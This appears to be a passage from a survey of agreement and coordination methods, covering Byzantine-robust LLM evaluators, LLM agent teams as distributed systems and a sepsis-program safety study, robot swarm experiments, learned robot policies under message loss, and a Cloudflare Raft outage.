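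The formula is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 85 and 90 and two Byzantine ones score it 0, the average is 51, but the median is 80.

On 100 multiple-choice questions, this method chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. Jo and Park did not run those two methods in full but assumed a particular rank for the leader's answer among all the answers, so the size of the advantage depends on that assumption. The method is also faster under attack because it needs one round of communication among the evaluators, whereas a group with a leader may have to start again each time the leader is Byzantine.

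In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, the method chose correctly with up to six Byzantine evaluators but failed with seven, even though the honest ones were still in the majority. The seven Byzantine evaluators gave identical scores while the honest evaluators' scores varied, which probably pulled the geometric median towards the false scores. An ordinary median of the total scores that Jo and Park list would still have favoured a correct answer, by 66 to 39.

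### Dividing the work

Agents that work together on a project have to coordinate their actions as well as agree on answers. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose using the theory of distributed computing to design such teams. They note that language-model agents, like networked computers, have only local information, work at the same time, communicate by messages and sometimes fail. The comparison is imperfect because messages in ordinary language can be ambiguous and an agent can fail by writing something plausible but wrong.

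The researchers first tested Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster s workers can finish a job than one worker:

1/((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the job that workers can do in parallel. Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if p is 0.9, and 1.2 times as fast if p is 0.2. Teams of up to five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, generally followed this pattern on programming projects with 20 parts.

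They then compared teams whose parts the researchers had assigned in advance with teams that divided the work themselves.

| | Assigned in advance | Divided by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed relative to one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams that organised themselves were typically slower than a single agent. Their members overwrote each other's files, started parts before the parts they depended on were ready, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that faster agents could take over work from slower ones. The comparison leaves out the work of making a good assignment, which the researchers did themselves. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave fault-tolerant consensus algorithms to future work, so their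 results support using distributed-systems theory to divide work, but their experiments do not test its guarantees about agreement.

### A named lead or an open discussion

Agents can divide work clearly among themselves and still leave an important job unassigned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both. The researchers measured how many cases the finished program caught and compared the team with a single agent doing the whole task.

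A more capable model did not make the team safer on this task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and about 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models.

The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. The table gives their estimates of the improvement over the basic team, across all five models.

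| Change | Improvement in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points |
| Shared document stating the safety requirements | 15.2 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Document and safety lead | 31.8 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |

The estimate for the group chat was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. As at the crossing, where both cars need to know who goes first, the programmers need to know which of them should act, and giving all eight the same instruction leaves that open until one is named.

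Srinivasan and colleagues also examined why the teams did worse than single agents. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix this. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the estimated difference between a single agent and a team fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. This may overstate how much the behaviours explain, because another language model identified them from the agents' transcripts and had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support its findings with quotations.

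In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller, ranging from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Combining a lead with a document was again the most reliable remedy, but the three behaviours accounted for less of the gap.

A safety lead also creates a new weak point, and these experiments included no faulty leads. Raft's servers elect a new leader when the old one goes silent, but a similar election would not help if the safety lead kept working and overlooked the same danger as everyone else.

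## Evidence from physical robots and running computer systems

On physical robots and in data centres, the assumptions behind a theorem about agreement can fail in ways that nobody planned for.

### Thirty-five robots choosing a nest

Honeybee scouts advertise a possible nest site by dancing, and they dance longer for a better one. In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023) programmed up to 35 Kilobots to choose between two imaginary sites in a similar way. A Kilobot is a robot 3.3 centimetres wide that moves on vibrating legs and sends infrared messages to nearby robots. The arena was a circle 40 centimetres across.

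An undecided robot stands still for about eight seconds and notes what the robots around it are advertising. It then starts to advertise site j with probability

pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ,

where πⱼ is its chance of finding site j by itself, fⱼ is the share of the robots it has detected that advertise site j, and λ sets how much it imitates. If πⱼ is 0.2, fⱼ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the probability is 0.38. The robot moves around while it advertises, for ten time steps if it chose the better site and seven if it chose the worse one, and then becomes undecided again. Some robots are therefore always undecided, and the group never reaches consensus in the strict sense. The researchers looked instead for a strong majority, with at least twice as many robots advertising the better site as the worse one.

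In the harder version of the task, the worse site was twice as easy to find. If every robot could hear every other, the theory predicts that without imitation about 48% would advertise the worse site and 34% the better one. With λ at 0.9, it predicts 9% for the worse site and 80% for the better one. The physical robots followed the same pattern over five runs per setting. Without imitation, the worse site usually had a simple majority, and with λ at 0.6 or more, the better site typically had a strong majority.

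This match is surprising because an undecided robot detected only about three others per time step. Movement seems to make up for the short range. In an emulator of the same robots, stationary robots needed a range of about 6.5 centimetres before most of the group was connected. When the researchers counted all contacts over eight seconds of movement, 3.75 centimetres was enough. The averaging theorem of Jadbabaie and colleagues also counts links over time. It leaves open whether moving agents will meet often enough, but the robots did so in a small, crowded arena with walls.

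The robots' behavior differed from the theory's predictions when the robots imitated a lot. If the worse site was also easier to find, results varied widely between runs, and some runs never reached a strong majority. Very small groups did not reach a strong majority at any of the three levels of imitation tested.

The researchers also had to make two of the theory's assumptions true. Because their infrared range varied, the robots ignored messages from more than 7 centimetres away. They made their decisions without a leader, but their common rounds relied on a central beacon that helped to synchronise their clocks. Two more robots amplified the beacon's signal.

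### Robots that sometimes ignore the group

Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, used 50 Kilobots with a range of 10 centimetres on a floor of red and blue cells. Red was the better option. As in the simulated floor-colour task, each robot broadcast its choice for longer if it rated that choice highly, and then updated it. The researchers compared two rules for the update:

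- **Direct switching:** the robot copies the first opinion it receives, as in the voter model.
- **Cross-inhibition:** a robot that receives the opposite opinion becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt an opinion.

In 5% of updates, a robot ignored the others and chose the colour of the floor beneath it. In half of the physical runs, the worse colour covered 70% of the floor, so these updates mostly favoured the wrong choice.

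The theory predicts that when the options are almost equally good, direct switching can leave the group split almost evenly, while cross-inhibition produces a clear majority, but sometimes for the worse option. Zakir and colleagues suggest that direct switching may suit swarms that report to a human operator, who can interpret a split as a sign that the options are close in quality. A swarm that has to act without an operator may do better with cross-inhibition.

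The final shares in 24 physical runs were close to these predictions. They deviated slightly near full agreement, probably because some robots got stuck at the walls. In simulations of the robots, the simplest equations predicted only the general pattern. To match the numbers closely, the researchers had to add the time that robots spend exploring and broadcasting.

Three runs per condition could have exposed a badly wrong theory, but they were too few to measure how often each rule succeeds. A rule that succeeded in all three runs could still have a true success rate below one half.

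The robot experiments also tested only one source of bias. In the equations, five stubborn robots in a swarm of 100 have the same effect as corrupting 5% of messages or having robots consult the floor in 5% of updates. This equivalence assumes a very large, well-mixed group, and the researchers warn that the three may have different effects in a real swarm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about malicious robots, which might gather in one place or choose which robots to mislead.

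### A learned policy on five robots

In *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a policy for five wheeled robots that had to pass through a narrow gap and regroup on the other side. Each robot had only its own position and goal, from which it computed a list of numbers to send to its neighbours. Its network combined the lists it received to compute a velocity. Training took place in a simulator where all messages arrived on time.

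They then moved the policy to physical robots in stages, which shows where performance was lost. A run succeeded if all five robots reached their goals without a collision. Each row is based on 192 runs.

| Where the policy ran | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| Physical robots, one central computer | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| Five separate programs on one computer | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
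| On the robots, with messages through a router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
| On the robots, with direct radio messages | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

Most of the extra time appears in the second row, where communication was still perfect, so it probably comes from the way real robots accelerate and turn. Most of the failures appear only when the robots run their own policies and exchange messages by radio. With direct messages, the success rate was 25.5 percentage points lower than in simulation, and 15.6 of those points were lost when the policies moved from one computer to the robots.

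In a separate test of the radio with five small computers, 44% of messages arrived with the standard settings at a rate of 200 per second. With better settings and a lighter load, about 84% arrived within 20 milliseconds and the rest were lost. At this loss rate, a robot with four neighbours misses at least one message in about half of all rounds if losses are independent.

An averaging rule could tolerate such losses, at least if the agents do not need the exact average. But a robot at the gap can collide before the next message arrives. When Blumenkamp and colleagues added delays to their simulation, success also fell sharply while the median time changed much less, which supports this explanation. A theorem about eventual agreement helps little with a task in which information is useless after about 50 milliseconds.

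*Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) proposes a filter that estimates the current situation when messages arrive late or not at all, and does not require retraining the policy. The filter made policies more robust on simulated benchmarks.

### Other trials of learned policies

Training can also prepare a policy for late and lost messages. In *EgoSwarm*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained robots this way to work together on household, industrial and cable-handling tasks. The robots learned without rewards, by imitating recordings of people and remotely controlled robots. The training included simulated delays and losses, and the policy gives older messages less weight. The physical robots succeeded in 72.2% of trials on average, but this figure alone does not show how much the preparation helped.

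*Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Multi-Robot Problems* (2024) reports trials on physical robots in the Robotarium, a shared robot laboratory at Georgia Tech. Every run succeeded even though the researchers removed each communication link with probability 0.1. The policy therefore tolerates link loss at the rate they chose, but real radio losses may come in bursts or affect several robots at once.

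Collision avoidance, as well as communication, can make physical robots behave differently from simulated ones. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) describes policies for gathering robots in one place. Collisions were acceptable in simulation, but the physical robots had a built-in safety layer that made them slow down, turn away or stop before they touched, so they ended further apart. If a designer defines agreement as coming within a certain distance, such a layer could make a policy that succeeds in simulation fail on physical robots. The same layer improved the robots' performance in another task, which required a controlled speed.

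Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, ran policies trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning on physical robots that divide the work of serving several machines. They found that the robots could coordinate safely under real conditions, although with their arms switched off. They also studied how the frequency of new commands affects the robots' performance.

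None of these trials compared a learned policy with a consensus rule on the same robots. One research group evolved a five-neuron network for the floor-colour task and compared it with the voter and majority rules in simulation, but ran only the network on its ten physical robots.

### Agreement inside a data centre

Data centres use designed agreement protocols every day. Databases often store most of their data without running a consensus protocol for every change. Instead, a primary server accepts changes and replica servers copy them. But the servers must agree on which one is the primary, because two primaries could accept conflicting changes. A small separate group of servers can use Paxos or Raft to keep a record of which server is the primary. The program etcd, for example, does this with Raft.

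Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes how this arrangement failed at Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites. On 2 November 2020, a network switch partly broke down. It still looked active to the machines connected to it but forwarded only some of their data. As a result, etcd server 1 lost contact with server 3, the leader, while both could still reach server 2.

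Server 1 treated the leader as failed, called an election and voted for itself. Server 2 kept voting for server 3. No election produced a leader that server 1 could reach, so server 1 kept calling new elections. Raft accepts no new entries during an election, and etcd could not record any changes until the switch recovered, six minutes after the fault began.

The assumption that a server is either available or unavailable failed, because server 3 was available to server 2 but not to server 1. Lianza and Snook first called this a Byzantine fault, but in a postscript they accept other engineers' correction that it was an omission fault, because messages went missing but no server sent false ones. The difference affects the remedy, since protecting against one Byzantine server would take at least four servers and a more complicated protocol, while omission faults need neither. One remedy for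 omission faults is pre-vote, an extension of Raft in which a server checks whether the others would support an election before starting one. Server 2 was still in contact with the leader and would have rejected the request, which would probably have prevented the repeated elections.

The system failed to satisfy the termination property of consensus, which the theorem of Fischer and colleagues shows can happen when messages do not arrive on time. It stopped running even though two of the three servers, a majority, could communicate throughout.

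### From six minutes to six and a half hours

The fault in the switch lasted six minutes, but customers had problems for six hours and 33 minutes. While etcd could not record changes, two groups of database servers could not report that their primaries were healthy, so the management software promoted a replica in each group. The promotions worked without losing data, but because of a defect in the software, all the other replicas had to be rebuilt from scratch.

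One of these databases authenticated users and depended on a replica to handle many of its requests. Without a replica, the new primary was overloaded. At times only 75% of requests to Cloudflare's API succeeded, and its customer dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal. Engineers sent some of the requests to replicas in another data centre until the first local replica was ready.

Cloudflare later fixed the defect and changed the settings that had triggered a promotion so quickly. Neither the defect nor the settings were part of Raft, so even a correct proof about Raft would not have revealed them. Lianza and Snook still defend simple protocols because they think a protocol with a known but rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers struggle to build and debug correctly.

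Implementations of a protocol can also contain errors. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes errors the company found by running a very simple workload while injecting realistic faults. The formal description of Raft covers the core protocol but leaves out details such as replacing a server or handling corrupted data. Antithesis sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but anyone who builds a working version of Raft has to fill them.

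### How few cases there are

*Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) notes that most studies of communication between learning agents stay within simulators or specific tasks. Studies of designed rules are similarly limited. In *SubCDM*, Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati (2025) used 100 simulated robots to test decisions made by part of a swarm, because testing at that scale would be difficult with a few physical robots.

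Researchers who run robots outside the laboratory may not collect the data needed to check a theorem. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) describes three robot swarms that performed for audiences. Spectators' bodies could block radio signals, and their phones and other devices used the same frequencies as the robots. The researchers did not systematically measure delays or lost messages, so the performances cannot show how much loss the robots tolerated.

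The number of runs can also make the tests look more varied than they were. The 192 runs in each row of the table above came from 16 sets of starting positions and goals, each repeated 12 times with one group of robots in one laboratory. A published report of a data centre outage shows that such a failure is possible, but we can't estimate how often to expect one without a count of similar systems that ran without trouble.

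Researchers could use existing equipment to compare the learned policy directly with a designed rule. Under the rule, the five robots at the gap would agree on an order, for example by sharing their distances from the gap for a few rounds and letting the closest go first. Researchers could test both methods over the same radio, from the same starting positions, and record every message. This could show whether agreeing first prevents enough collisions to justify the extra waiting.
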